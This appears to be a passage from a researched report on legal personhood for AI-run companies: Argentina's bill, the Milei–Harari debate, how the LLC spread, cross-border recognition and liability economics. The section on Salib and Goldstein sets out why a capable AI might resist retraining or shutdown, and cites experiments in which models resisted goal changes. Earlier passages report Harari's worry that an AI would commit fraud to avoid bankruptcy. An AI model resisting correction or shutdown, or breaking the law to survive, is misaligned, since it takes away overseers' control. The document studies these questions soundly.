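A DAO's representative who follows instructions and does not monitor the protocol might therefore owe nothing when the protocol causes harm. The duty to supervise AI may not help the victim either, because it applies to a management body, and a DAO need not have a conventional one.

Under article 262, the promoter has unlimited liability only for the obligations of forming and registering the DAO, such as a notary's unpaid bill. Once the DAO is registered, it takes over those obligations and the promoter is released from them. The promoter is never liable for the DAO's business activities. The Next Web overstated this safeguard when it cited the promoter's unlimited liability as one reason the bill keeps a human being "on the hook" for the company's debts.

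### Milei, Harari and Suleyman

Milei had compared his plan to the Dutch East India Company, the seventeenth-century trading giant. The Next Web reports that Yuval Noah Harari, who had warned leaders at Davos in January about AI legal persons, reminded Milei that the company burned down the port of Jayakarta in 1619 and went on to rule the region as a private empire. In Harari's version of the comparison, Buenos Aires could become a "new Batavia", after the colonial capital that the Dutch built on Jayakarta's ruins.

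Harari also objected that an AI running a company is likely to be reckless because it can't be sent to prison, and that AI is good at finding loopholes. Milei answered on 18 June in an official statement, *Legal personhood for AI companies* (Oficina del Presidente, 2026).

Milei's main argument is about assets. Legal personality lets an organisation have a net worth and gathers its legal relationships in one place. If AI-run firms are riskier than others, he reasons, their victims have a greater need for identifiable assets to claim against. This holds when an agent outlives its owner and goes on trading, because creditors then have a company to sue. But it fails in Ana's case, where the company prevents the wholesaler from claiming her savings. The argument also supports companies in general, which Argentina already has, and gives no particular reason to create an automated kind.

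Milei thinks Harari contradicts himself on punishment. Harari apparently also argued that bankruptcy would be like death for an AI, which would do anything to avoid it. If so, Milei replies, the AI has more to lose than a human executive and would probably keep strictly to the law. But fear of prison deters executives from crime, whereas fear of bankruptcy would push an AI to avoid running out of money, and fraud is sometimes a way to do that. It is also doubtful that bankruptcy would be like death for an AI, because the same model could be running a thousand other companies when one fails.

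Milei could have given a better answer by pointing out that, under his own bill, an automated company has a human administrator, whom a court could punish for a deliberate crime. Instead, he accepted Harari's description of a firm with no one to jail, and promised only that autonomous firms would face the same penalties as companies whose human managers break the law. Harari's objection still holds when an AI agent commits a fraud that no human planned or noticed, because the company can pay a fine but the administrator is at most careless.

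Milei argues that people exploit loopholes too, and that nobody proposed abolishing companies after the Enron scandal. That is a fair argument against a ban. He also suggests that loopholes can be closed, but his bill would make this harder. Article 2 bars the public registries from issuing rules that restrict or add conditions to the law, so closing a loophole could often require a new act of Congress.

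Milei is right about the history of the Dutch East India Company. The Dutch state gave it the power to govern territory, wage war and sign treaties, and the bill gives automated companies no such powers. Milei adds that authoritarianism comes from governments, because only they have a monopoly on power, and that an ordinary company is always "one step away from irrelevance". This rather understates what a very rich company can do without an army. Still, Harari's example applies much more to a government that hands over public powers than to one that updates its companies law.

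Milei also expects AI to make it easier to start a business, which would mean more and smaller firms. That may happen, but more firms would not necessarily mean more owners, because article 24 would let one owner form any number of single-member companies. He is reassured that the Industrial Revolution unfolded over two centuries, though he concedes that change is faster now. Article 251 would give a registry 24 hours to register a new simplified company.

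Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft sided with Harari. According to The Next Web, he wrote that AI agents deserve no more legal standing than a laptop, which is consistent with his 2025 essay. This is a fair objection to the phrase "non-human corporation" but not to the bill, because an AI agent under article 14 has roughly the same legal standing as the company's laptop.

### The hearings in the Senate

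Sturzenegger defended the bill before the Senate's general legislation committee on 24 June. He told senators there was no reason to think that non-human companies would be less safe (Ybarra, 2026, *Sturzenegger fue al Senado y defendió la creación de sociedades no humanas*). The bill drew objections over liability, state control, money laundering and jobs, according to Muñoz (2026), in *Sturzenegger defendió la reforma que abre la puerta a empresas con IA*.

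The bill then stalled until 11 August, when the governing party revived it in committee despite criticism of Sturzenegger's reforms, Ybarra (2026) reported in *Senado*. Company lawyers and technology entrepreneurs testified that month, according to Senado de la Nación's *Con abogados y emprendedores, continuó el tratamiento sobre la Ley General*. La Prensa's *El Senado retomó el debate sobre reforma de la Ley de Sociedades* (2026) reported that specialists at the 19 August hearing were divided.

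The government's draft supports some of these objections more than others. It would clearly weaken state control. Besides the limit on registries, inspectors would need a court order to examine any part of a DAO's protocol that is a trade secret or protected as intellectual property, even though that part might explain what went wrong. The money-laundering objection is weaker, given the identity checks on token holders and the compliance officer, though much would depend on how well the checks work. As for jobs, a company can replace its staff with software whether or not it calls itself automated.

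At the August hearing, Patricia Bullrich, who leads the governing party in the Senate, promised to make responsibility for automated companies "much more" solid, with humans responsible for them. El Día's *Reformar las reformas* (2026) reported that the new wording would require a human or legal entity to be responsible for the company, and concluded that this would rule out companies with no human participation.

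The draft had already ruled that out for ordinary companies, in articles 88 and 92. Bullrich's explanation was also less strict than her promise, because she spoke of having at least one juridical person in the management body with the competence to control the automated systems. Having one company supervise another helps creditors only if the supervisor has money or a human is liable for its failures. An amendment would change more if it closed the gap for simplified companies, or made a DAO's representative liable for carelessness.

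### A rival bill built on human responsibility

Marcela Pagano, a member of the lower house, has proposed an alternative, the *Régimen de Modernización Societaria, Jurisdicción Ágil y Responsabilidad Humana*. She agrees with the government that the 1972 law is out of date, but would amend it instead of replacing it. Under her slogan, "Argentina 24 hours, but without ghost companies", founders could register a low-risk company in a day and would face stricter duties afterwards.

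Pagano's bill would expressly give automated companies full legal personality and limited liability, and would presume that using AI to run a company is lawful. In exchange, every automated company would have to keep at least one human, resident in Argentina, who answers for the system's lawful operation and for the company's duties to tax authorities, workers and consumers.

If the post stays empty for more than 30 days, the enforcement rule suspends limited liability for obligations that arise during the vacancy, and the administrators and members who tolerated it must pay those debts themselves. This would give owners a strong reason to keep the post filled. The government's draft has rules for replacing a missing administrator, but owners who ignore them do not automatically lose limited liability.

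Larger or riskier automated companies would also need insurance against harm from their systems, and all automated companies would have to keep records that would let a court reconstruct important automated decisions. Both requirements would help Jonas. If a DAO operated anonymously, anyone who governed the protocol in practice or profited from it would have unlimited liability.

Ana's wholesaler would gain less, because a supplier is not a tax authority, a worker or a consumer. The responsible human being would not obviously owe it anything as long as the post was filled. The bill also does not require that person to have any money or any control over the software. Owners might hire someone with neither, who lends a name and an address to dozens of companies. Pagano would let courts hold the owners directly liable if they used AI structures abusively to harm others, but the wholesaler would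 first have to prove the abuse.

### The provinces and the votes

The provinces, which run their own company registries, have a different complaint. In *Resolución Nº 14*, the Senate of Corrientes, a north-eastern province, objected to six of the bill's articles, none of which is about AI. They cover registration and its deadlines, a national register under the Justice Ministry, and a duty on every registry to go digital within one or two years. The provincial Senate invoked the powers that the provinces never handed to the federal government, and called on Corrientes' national senators to raise this when they consider the bill. Pagano's bill avoids the dispute by letting provinces choose whether to join a shared network of registries.

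This matters because national senators represent provinces, and the government does not have enough votes on its own. After a setback over its land bill and delays to other deregulation plans, it was still negotiating changes to win votes at the end of August, according to *El proyecto de Sturzenegger que Bullrich busca destrabar* (Beraza, 2026). A senator could support automated companies but vote against the bill over registries, or the reverse.

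As of early December 2026, there is no sign that the committee has sent the bill to the full Senate, and the lower house would also have to approve it. If neither chamber passes it by the end of the 2027 parliamentary year, it will lapse. If Congress does pass it, the law will take effect 180 days after publication, so no one could register an automated company under it before mid-2027.

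## How does a new kind of legal person spread from one jurisdiction to others?

A new kind of legal person can spread when other legislatures copy the law that created it, or when companies formed under that law do business elsewhere. Copying requires a vote in each new place, but a company can usually register to do business there by filing a form and paying a fee. The limited liability company (LLC) spread by copying, very slowly until a federal tax ruling in 1988 made it attractive, and then to every US state within eight years. A company run by AI could spread much sooner by doing business in other jurisdictions, since US states and most other countries accept companies formed elsewhere.

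### Four reasons to follow another government

Policy diffusion occurs when one government's choice of policy changes the chance that others adopt it. *Transnational diffusion*, a research review, groups the explanations into learning, competition, emulation (usually called imitation) and coercion. Each of these mechanisms should leave different evidence.

A government learns when it adopts a policy because the policy worked somewhere else. In the case of AI legal status, its legislators would ask how many AI-run companies another country had registered and how many had left unpaid debts. Adoptions would rise or fall with the results.

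A government competing for business may adopt a new kind of legal person before there are any results, because it fears losing firms to a rival. The signs of this competition are talk of registration fees and adoptions that cluster among places that want the same firms. Argentina's government has said openly that it wants to attract AI businesses.

Imitation means copying a larger or more admired government without checking whether the policy worked. The best evidence of imitation is often a law's wording. Legislators in several US states copied a mention of atmospheric gases into their bills against AI personhood, which is hard to explain as a lesson from experience.

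A new kind of legal person can spread through coercion, when a more powerful government orders other jurisdictions to adopt it, pays them to do so or punishes those that refuse. If so, adoptions should come after the order or the money, and should be rare outside that government's reach.

*The Mechanisms of Policy Diffusion* (Shipan and Volden, 2008) examined antismoking rules in the 675 largest US cities between 1975 and 2000 and found evidence of four ways policies spread: cities learned from earlier adopters, competed with nearby cities, imitated larger ones and gave way to state governments. The effect of imitation faded soonest. Larger cities were better at learning and less likely to imitate, according to the Ford School of Public Policy's *Health policy diffusion both horizontal and vertical*. A similar test isn't yet possible for AI legal status because four state laws are too few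 for statistical analysis, so the evidence has to come from dates, wording and what legislators said.

Similar laws can also appear without diffusion. For example, ChatGPT's popularity could have led ten legislatures to ban AI personhood without any of them looking at the others. Gilardi (2016) therefore separates diffusion, which is a process, from convergence, which is policies becoming more alike. Governments can also follow one another in abandoning a policy.

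### The limited liability company, 1977 to 1996

The limited liability company (LLC) began with one oil company's tax problem. In the United States, a corporation pays tax on its profits, and its shareholders generally pay tax again when they receive those profits as dividends. A partnership pays no income tax. Instead, its partners pay tax on their shares of the profit and can often deduct their shares of a loss, but ordinary partners are liable for the partnership's debts.

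Hamilton Brothers Oil Company, based in Denver, wanted a partnership's tax treatment and a corporation's limited liability for risky exploration abroad. It first used a Panamanian type of company, the *limitada*, which offered both (Hamill, 1998, *The Origins Behind the Limited Liability Company*). But Panama capped a *limitada*'s capital at $500,000 and allowed only individuals to hold shares, and nobody was sure that American courts would respect the owners' limited liability.

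The firm's advisers drafted an American version and took it to Alaska in 1975. It failed there twice, apparently for unrelated political reasons, although it passed the state Senate by 14 to 4 in 1976. The advisers then took an identical bill to Wyoming, which enacted it on 4 March 1977 without apparent struggle. Hamill attributes this to determined sponsors, a small and approachable legislature, and a lack of organised opposition.

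The statute was not enough, because the firm also needed a favourable ruling from the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax agency. The IRS had refused to rule on a bill that was not yet law, so the firm could apply only after Wyoming had acted. After waiting more than three years, the firm received a favourable private ruling in November 1980, but at almost the same time the IRS proposed regulations that would have taxed every LLC as a corporation. Equipment-leasing firms and Americans with businesses abroad protested because the regulations threatened their arrangements. The IRS backed down in early 1983 and then studied the matter for more than five years.

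Florida was the only state to follow Wyoming in that period. It passed an LLC law in 1982, presumably to attract capital. Fewer than 100 businesses nationwide chose the LLC form.

The breakthrough came on 2 September 1988 with the IRS's *Wyoming Limited Liability Company Is Classified as a Partnership* (1988), a public ruling on which any taxpayer could rely. The agency applied a test with four features typical of corporations, and gave each equal weight:

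- limited liability
- central management
- continuity of life, meaning that the business survives the loss of a member
- free transfer of ownership

The company in the ruling had 25 members and owned property. It counted as a partnership because it had only two of the four features, limited liability and central managers. It lacked the other two because it would dissolve if a member died or left, unless all the others agreed to continue, and nobody could buy a full membership without everyone's consent.

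The table shows what happened next, using Hamill's figures and counting the District of Columbia as a state.

| Year | New LLC laws | Running total | New LLCs formed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1977 | 1 (Wyoming) | 1 | Very few |
| 1982 | 1 (Florida) | 2 | Very few |
| 1990 | 2 | 4 | Not given |
| 1991 | 4 | 8 | About 1,700 |
| 1992 | 10 | 18 | About 7,000 |
| 1993 | 18 | 36 | About 23,000 |
| 1994 | 12 | 48 | About 64,000 |
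| 1995–96 | 3 | 51 | About 115,000 in 1995 |

Alaska rejected the limited liability company (LLC) in 1975 and 1976, but passed a law allowing it in June 1994. According to an Alaska Legislature file from the period, 34 states already allowed LLCs and most of the rest were expected to do so. By 2017, nearly 2.7 million LLCs were filing federal tax returns (Hamill 2021, *Some Musings as LLCs Approach the Fifty-Year Milestone*).

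Judging by the dates, the IRS ruling explains the spread much better than Wyoming's statute, which only one other state had followed in eleven years. A 1986 tax reform also contributed by making corporations a more expensive way to earn profits, so many more businesses wanted an alternative. Adoption took two years to start after the ruling, and Hamill thinks doubt over whether other states would respect an LLC's limited liability probably slowed it. But without Wyoming's law, the IRS would have had no American LLC to rule on.

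The mechanism that spread LLC statutes among the states is harder to identify. It was not coercion, because the federal government did not order any state to act. Alaska's senators had noted in 1976 that the state might earn fees from LLCs as Delaware did from corporations, which suggests competition. After 1990, American Bar Association committees wrote a prototype statute, answered state drafters' questions and pressed the IRS to relax its test. That looks like learning, with lawyers carrying lessons from state to state. Some states must also have reacted separately to the same IRS ruling.

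The tax test also tied LLCs to their members, which matters for AI. To be taxed as a partnership, an LLC normally had to dissolve easily when a member left. From 1997 the IRS let LLCs choose partnership taxation without passing the test, and states then removed many of the rules that dissolved an LLC when a member left. Bayern's company without members depends on these relaxed laws.

Tax is unlikely to hold back AI-run companies, because the IRS treats an LLC that follows a program's decisions as an LLC. Founders are more likely to worry about whether banks will deal with the company and whether foreign courts will respect its limited liability. If Argentina passes its bill, the automated company could go almost unused for years, as Wyoming's LLC did, and then become popular once a large trading partner settled those doubts.

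### How a company crosses a border

Bayern's argument relies on the internal affairs doctrine, which leaves a company's internal management to the law of the state that formed it. A company that does business in another state must normally register there, appoint a local agent to receive lawsuits and pay a fee. Such a company is legally "foreign" whether it was formed in Delaware or Argentina.

LoPucki points out that the home state decides more than the phrase "internal affairs" suggests. Its law also determines who may form a company, what the founders must disclose and how far humans must take part in running it. Courts often apply the same law when deciding whether creditors can collect from the owners. If Ana's LLC was formed in Delaware and the unpaid wholesaler sues in Ohio, the judge would probably apply Delaware's rules on piercing the veil. Ohio's courts also could not dissolve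 the company, because only the state that created it can.

The European Union reached a similar position through its Court of Justice. In *Centros* (1999), a Danish couple had registered a company in Britain, where it did no business, to trade in Denmark without putting up the capital that Danish law required. The court held that Denmark could not refuse to register the company's branch. In *Überseering* (2002), German courts had refused to let a Dutch company sue because it had moved its centre of administration to Germany, and the Court of Justice held that Germany had to accept its legal capacity. In *VALE* (2012), which concerned an Italian company that wanted to become a Hungarian one, the court held that a member state that lets its own companies convert from one form to another must offer the same to companies from elsewhere in the EU.

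Host governments keep some power to refuse foreign companies or impose conditions on them. Under *Centros*, member states can still act against fraud. They can also restrict foreign companies if the rule does not discriminate, serves an important public interest and goes no further than necessary. A rule that every company must name a responsible human might well pass that test, but a refusal to deal with any company that lets software make its decisions probably would not.

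Some European countries also apply the "real seat" doctrine, under which a company must incorporate where its central administration is. If it incorporates elsewhere, the courts may treat it as unincorporated, and its owners can lose their limited liability. EU law protects companies from other member states against this, and a 1954 treaty probably protects American ones in Germany. A company from a permissive country with no such treaty would lack this protection if someone ran it from Berlin. LoPucki answers that it could first re-register in an EU country, but it would then have to meet that country's rules, and a German limited company must have a human managing director.

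Japan's law bars a foreign company from trading there continuously if its head office is in Japan or its main purpose is to do business in Japan. California applies parts of its corporate law to some companies incorporated elsewhere that mainly operate in the state, and New York applies its rules on directors' liability to such companies if they do business there. LoPucki thinks these American rules would hardly hinder a company controlled by an algorithm, because they govern dealings between shareholders and directors, who in such a company would be stand-ins carrying out the algorithm's instructions.

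A company can also move its legal home to another jurisdiction. LoPucki checked the laws of the Cayman Islands, China, Germany, India, Japan, Switzerland, the United Kingdom and a free-trade zone in the United Arab Emirates. Six of the eight let companies move in and out by at least one method, such as a merger or a sale of all their assets. China and Japan offered no way to move in or out. Delaware and Nevada let a foreign company exist under their law and its home law at once, so it could leave quickly if its home government turned hostile.

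All eight places in the same survey required a company to have at least one member or shareholder when it was formed, so none offered a direct equivalent of Bayern's LLC with no members. A founder could still try setting up two companies that own each other, which only Britain and Switzerland clearly prohibited.

### An AI-run company in a state with a personhood ban

No court appears to have decided whether a state that bans AI personhood must recognise an AI-run company from a more permissive country. The answer probably depends on what the other country has made a legal person.

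Suppose Argentina passes its bill, and Ana's automated company opens a warehouse in Utah. Utah's ban should not stop the company, just as it does not stop an American LLC that follows a program's decisions. The uniform act on which Utah based its LLC statute does not let officials reject a foreign LLC merely because its home law is different.

If another country, or another state such as Nevada, made an AI system itself a legal person, Utah's courts could not recognize it as one.

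A foreign company with only software inside it would again be the difficult case, because a lawyer could argue that it is just the software under another name. Utah could also use the general power of US states to exclude companies from elsewhere, as long as it does not interfere with interstate commerce. According to Blaszczyk's *Decentralized Autonomous Organizations and Regulatory Competition*, Tennessee already excludes decentralised organisations based outside the United States by refusing them a certificate of authority, the permit to do business in the state.

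Refusing the certificate usually has a limited effect. In most states, an unregistered company cannot sue in the state's courts, but its contracts are still valid and other people can still sue it. A company that only takes online orders from outside the state generally does not need the certificate, because that is interstate commerce. An AI-run business selling subscriptions from abroad might therefore never need one from Utah.

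A court would also have to consider who gains if it refuses to recognise the company. If Ana is a member, refusal might help a Utah supplier, because Ana could then owe the debt personally. If the company has no members, refusal would leave the supplier with nobody to sue, so a Utah judge would have a good reason to recognise the company, at least until it had paid.

### Where a company can be stopped in practice

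Even when courts recognise a company, banks, tax offices and other bodies ask who owns or controls it. These checks apply where the company does business, so its home country cannot waive them.

| Point of control | What the company normally has to show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Bank account | Which human being controls it, and who its main owners are | A stand-in can apply, and software can hold cryptocurrency |
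| Report of beneficial owners | Which human beings ultimately own or control it | Governments often do not verify the answers |
| Tax number | In the United States, a human "responsible party" | That person can leave afterwards |
| Licence | In trades such as lending or money transfer, the identity and record of owners and managers | Most businesses do not need one |
| Insurance | Whatever the insurer asks about the business and who runs it | It matters only where a law or a customer demands cover |

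A beneficial owner is the human being who ultimately owns or controls a company. The Financial Action Task Force, the intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering, requires its members to make the identities of beneficial owners available to the authorities. Its definition covers only human beings, so a company with nobody in control would have to say so or name somebody falsely. LoPucki finds some hope in this, because investigators report that front men usually confess when the police confront them. Arbel and colleagues compare tying AI agents' actions to human beings with the identity checks that banks make on their customers.

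The checks have often been easy to pass. The political scientist J.C. Sharman and colleagues sent 7,462 requests for anonymous companies to 3,773 company-formation firms in 181 countries. Almost half of the firms did not ask for proper identification, and 22 percent asked for no identity documents. LoPucki tested Delaware's checks with a corporation that had no directors. Delaware accepted its 2016 annual report without a director's name, and the state's website still listed the company as in good standing in August 2017.

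Banks were somewhat stricter about identity. In an earlier test Sharman approached 54 firms, and 17 were willing to form a company without independent proof of identity. Only two of the 17 would also supply an anonymous bank account, and another five would supply an account without notarised documents. Sharman still opened an online account with one of the five largest American banks, using a scanned driving licence that showed an old address. But that bank was given a person's name, which the Nevada company's documents did not contain.

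In 2018 LoPucki did not consider a law requiring companies to disclose their owners viable in the United States, where a bill had been stuck in Congress for nearly a decade. But in January 2021 Congress passed the Corporate Transparency Act, which required most small companies to report their beneficial owners. In 2025 the Treasury exempted American companies but kept the requirement for foreign companies that register to do business in a state, though they need not report owners who are US persons. An AI-run company from Argentina could therefore face a check that an identical company from Wyoming would avoid.

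### Will states compete to host AI-run companies?

Lynn LoPucki expects governments to compete for AI-run companies by steadily loosening their requirements. Governments together earn billions of dollars a year from company formation and registration, and a company that dislikes one government's rules can choose another's. LoPucki therefore thinks the competition will end in "no meaningful regulation at all". A legislature that required human control would lose registrations and achieve little, because founders would register elsewhere. A rule against companies run by algorithms would work only if nearly every jurisdiction adopted it.

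Matt Blaszczyk replied in 2024 in the article subtitled *A Race Without a Cause*, which examines the special company forms that Vermont, Wyoming and Tennessee created for decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs). If LoPucki were right, these forms would be laxer than the ordinary LLC, but they are stricter. Besides Wyoming's test of human control, Blaszczyk cites Tennessee's default rule that a majority of members must take part in a vote, which is unrealistic for groups whose members rarely vote.

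Delaware's ordinary LLC has none of these requirements, and its members can agree to remove almost any duty they owe one another. Blaszczyk notes that several prominent blockchain projects chose it. In Blaszczyk's view, the special forms were mostly branding and could not compete by offering looser rules, because the ordinary LLC's rules were already minimal. Some organisers wanted no legal form at all and hoped that the authorities could not reach them. Blaszczyk admits that measuring how well the special forms work would need a quantitative study.

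Blaszczyk's reply is convincing about DAO statutes but much less reassuring about AI, because Blaszczyk accepts Bayern's argument that an ordinary LLC can already run without human beings. If Delaware has no rules left to relax, the absence of a race to relax them is no evidence of safety. LoPucki could agree with nearly everything Blaszczyk says about the LLC and still be just as worried.

Events since 2018 give LoPucki mixed support. Wyoming tightened its DAO law in 2022 by requiring human control, the kind of change that competition was supposed to make impossible. But it left its ordinary LLC alone, so the change put little business at risk. The Corporate Transparency Act supports LoPucki's view that state legislatures would not require disclosure themselves, since Congress had to do it. The Treasury's retreat in 2025 shows that such a reform can be fragile even at national level. LoPucki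 also called companies run by algorithms inevitable, yet the best-documented AI-run businesses still have human owners. Criminal ones, which LoPucki expected to come first, would be harder to find.

LoPucki's argument is weakest where it assumes that only the law of a company's home state matters. A bank in Ohio follows American rules on identifying its customers whether the company comes from Ohio, Nevada or the Marshall Islands. A government that wants a human behind every company can therefore require one through banks, licensing offices or tax agencies, without persuading every other government to change its company law. This would work better against companies that need ordinary customers and suppliers than against those that operate entirely in cryptocurrency.

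### Why bans spread more easily than new company forms

A new company form needs people outside the legislature to accept it. The LLC needed the IRS to decide how to tax it, then lawyers to recommend it, and then courts in other states to respect it. Any of them could hold it back, and the IRS did for eleven years. Once the IRS settled the tax question, businesses and their lawyers in every state had a reason to press for a law, and states could expect registration fees. Eighteen legislatures passed LLC laws in 1993 alone.

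A personhood ban takes effect on the date in the statute without anyone's cooperation. It costs the state no fees and requires no company to change what it does, and legislators can copy the text from another state. Within four years of Idaho's 2022 law, four US states, including Idaho, had adopted a ban or an equivalent definition, whereas the LLC had two adopters after eleven years.

Because little money is at stake, supporters also have less reason to push hard for bans on AI personhood. Oklahoma's bill passed the House by a wide margin but stalled in the Senate, and the delay cost no business money. A publicised attempt to make an AI system a legal person could give sponsors more urgency, as the 1988 ruling did for the LLC. So far no such attempt has come close to succeeding in the United States. South Africa's patent for an AI inventor did not spread to other jurisdictions, as it came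 with no reasoning for them to follow and little commercial benefit.

A new legal form is harder to withdraw once businesses depend on it. Wyoming could drop full management by smart contract after eight months because hardly anyone had used it, but no state could realistically abolish the LLC now that millions exist. Businesses don't depend on a ban on AI personhood in the same way, so a legislature that wanted to attract AI-run companies could repeal one fairly easily.

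## Would legal status make AI agents easier to hold to account?

Legal status would help most with AI agents that have no owner, or whose owner a court cannot find. When a known person or company runs an agent, making the agent a separate legal person could make matters worse, because the people behind it could leave it with debts it cannot pay. In both cases, the result depends much more on how much money the agent holds than on its legal status.

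### What status would add

When an AI agent outlives its owner, its creditors have nobody to sue. If the agent were a legal person with its own bank account, they could win a judgment against it and collect from the account.

Leibo and colleagues describe a harder case in which an agent built on open-source code manipulates a market. Programmers all over the world may have contributed to the code, and a victim might be unable to show that any one of them was responsible. If the victim could sue the agent itself, they would not need to show this. A court could then seize the agent's money and order the "arrest" of its core software.

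President Milei's defence of Argentina's bill relies on the same hope that victims will find assets to claim. But legal status only lets an agent own money, and somebody still has to give it some or let it keep what it earns.

Legal status would also let an AI agent make promises and enforce the promises people make to it. In Filan's *44* (2025), a podcast interview, the law professor Peter Salib pointed out that if an OpenAI model controlled a cryptocurrency wallet today, the company's chief executive could empty it, and legally the coins would never have belonged to the model. That would not change how a simple purchasing agent behaves, but Salib is thinking of much more capable systems, whose behaviour might depend on whether they expect people to keep a bargain.

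### Why a capable AI system might keep its word

Salib and Goldstein, in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), argue that a few economic rights would give such systems a reason to cooperate with people. Their concern is violent conflict, not unpaid invoices. The argument runs as follows:

1. AI systems are property, so their developers decide what happens to them. A system that shares 40 percent of its developer's goals is worth less than a replacement that shares 80 percent, so the developer will want to retrain it or switch it off.
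2. Either would stop the system from achieving its own goals. It therefore has a reason to resist, and people who expect resistance have a reason to disable it quickly.
3. Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, although both would be better off in peace. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.
4. Threatening the system with punishment changes little, because it already expects its developer to shut it down. Promising never to shut it down does not help either, because people could break the promise later.
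5. A treaty in which the two sides agree not to destroy each other is worthless, since no court would be left to enforce it. But courts can enforce ordinary trades, such as a cancer cure in return for computing time.
6. Trade makes both sides richer and can continue indefinitely, whereas an attack ends it. If the future trade is worth more than winning, both sides should keep the peace.

Salib and Goldstein would therefore let these systems make contracts, own property and sue people who wrong them, as companies already can. They think political rights such as voting are probably unnecessary, and their case does not require AI to be conscious. They also think the rights they propose would make punishment work. A system that expects its developer to delete it anyway has nothing to lose by committing fraud, but one with savings and valuable contracts could lose them.

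The argument applies only to systems that can plan and whose goals differ somewhat from people's. In the interview, Salib accepted that they must also be strong enough to be a threat, but not so strong that they have little to fear from a war. Ana's purchasing agent is well below that range. Developers are trying to build systems within it, but nobody knows how long a rapidly improving system would stay there.

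The system must also expect trade to last. Suppose an attack would gain it 100 once, while trade gains it 10 a year. If it thinks trade has a 95 percent chance each year of continuing into the next, future trade is worth 10 divided by 0.05, or 200, and attacking would be a mistake. At 80 percent, trade is worth only 50, and it would gain more by attacking. Salib and Goldstein reject a right not to be shut down partly because people could withdraw it, but a legislature could also repeal the right to own property. Their best answer is that people would profit from the trade too and would not want to end it.

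Finally, people must have something to sell. Salib and Goldstein expect that they will, even if AI becomes better at every job. An AI system that can earn far more by designing drugs than by checking paperwork gains by paying a person to check the paperwork. Economists call this comparative advantage. It shows that an AI system does better by trading with people than by ignoring them, but not that trading is better than taking the land and energy they use.

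Filan objected that sellers usually keep their promises to protect their reputations, so lawsuits aren't needed. Salib agreed that reputation is a large part of why people keep promises, but thinks it works best among people who deal with one another repeatedly, and that trade between strangers needs courts to fall back on. This is plausible for human economies but untested for AI systems, since no capable system has yet had property to lose. Salib and Goldstein cite experiments in which existing models resisted attempts to change their goals, but these support only the second step of the argument.

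### Why a company with little money takes too little care

For the agents people use now, the most serious objection is financial. An activity might have a 1 percent chance each year of causing 10 million dollars of harm, and a precaution costing 60,000 dollars a year might cut that chance to 0.2 percent. Expected harm would fall from 100,000 dollars a year to 20,000, a saving of 80,000, so the precaution would be worth buying.

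A company with only 1 million dollars cannot lose more than that, so its expected loss is 10,000 dollars a year without the precaution and 2,000 with it. The precaution costs 60,000 dollars and would save the company only 8,000, so the company skips it. If the accident happens, the victims bear the other 9 million dollars.

| | Society as a whole | Company with 1 million dollars |
|---|---|---|
| Loss if the accident happens | $10,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
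| Expected yearly loss without the precaution | $100,000 | $10,000 |
| Expected yearly loss with it | $20,000 | $2,000 |
| Saving | $80,000 | $8,000 |
| Cost of the precaution | $60,000 | $60,000 |

Economists call this the judgment-proof problem. The company would need to have 7.5 million dollars at stake for the precaution to pay for itself. The calculation does not depend on AI, and a human manager who cared only about profit would make the same choice. But a human manager may also fear prison, a ruined career or a bad conscience. If software makes the decisions and nobody supervises it, the company's money may be the only thing at risk.

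Giving an AI agent legal status can make the people who run it less careful, even though it adds a defendant. If Ana runs a risky agent in her own name, the victim can claim her house and savings. If the agent becomes a legal person that is solely liable for its acts, the victim can claim only what Ana chose to put into it.

Even without a law giving chatbots legal status, Air Canada argued before a Canadian tribunal in 2024 that its website chatbot was legally distinct from the airline and responsible for its own actions. The tribunal disagreed and ordered the airline to compensate the customer. Stanger and Schneier (2026), in *Humans Have Rights. Machines Do Not*, see the claim as part of a pattern in which companies treat a chatbot's words as protected speech when a state regulates them and as the machine's own doing when they cause harm. Making chatbots legal persons would give Air Canada's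 argument the legal basis it lacked. Pasquale (2024), in *Debunking Robot Rights Metaphysically, Ethically, and Legally*, warns that robot rights could protect the companies behind today's AI from legal accountability.

### Ten companies and one model

Claudio Zucca of the European Investment Bank explains in a November 2026 paper why the obvious remedy, making the company hold more money, may fail for AI. The abstract appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities* (2026). He treats AI personhood as a grant of limited liability and a separate pool of assets, and asks when owners and developers would still take proper care.

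One difficulty is that AI entities cost almost nothing to create, so an owner can divide an activity among many of them. Suppose the law requires every company in the example to hold 1 million dollars, and the owner splits the activity equally among ten such companies. Each has a 0.1 percent chance of causing the 10 million dollars of harm, and its share of the precaution costs 6,000 dollars. The precaution would cut that chance to 0.02 percent and save each company an average of 800 dollars a year, so all ten skip it.

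Together, the ten companies hold 10 million dollars, enough to pay for the accident in full, but the victims can claim only the million held by the company that caused it. A single company with 10 million would have bought the precaution, which would have saved it 80,000 dollars a year. The legislature could raise the minimum to 7.5 million per company, but then ten companies would have to set aside 75 million dollars to cover a harm of 10 million.

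Owners were splitting businesses long before AI. In *Walkovszky v. Carlton* (1966), a taxi owner had divided his fleet among ten corporations, each with two cabs and the minimum insurance. New York's highest court held that this alone did not make him personally liable to a pedestrian injured by one of the cabs. Zucca finds that owners keep most of their protection even if each entity contains a few units of the activity, as in the taxi case, instead of one. A taxi owner still has to form each corporation and buy a cab for it, but an AI agent could divide itself among new companies as often as registries allowed.

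The other difficulty arises even if every company has a different owner. Suppose ten companies each hold 1 million dollars, and each runs the full 1 percent annual risk of causing 10 million dollars of harm. If their accidents are unrelated, two or more will happen in about 0.4 percent of years, so the companies could pool their 10 million dollars and pay victims in full almost every year.

If all ten run the same AI model, one defect could make them all fail at once. On average, this would cause 100 million dollars of harm in one year out of a hundred. The pool would still hold only 10 million, so victims would receive a tenth of what they were owed. Pooling would no longer add any protection, even though the average yearly harm would still be 1 million dollars.

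In that case the developer of the model is usually best placed to prevent the harm. Zucca notes that under current rules the developer bears only a small fraction of the loss caused by defects in its model, and compares this to securitisation, in which a lender packages its loans and sells them to investors. Lenders must generally keep at least 5 percent of the risk in what they sell. The same share of the 90 million dollars that the ten companies leave unpaid in the example would be 4.5 million. Zucca concludes that the developer would have to bear nearly all of the 90 million to take proper care. If nobody can observe its safety work, it would have to bear the full 100 million.

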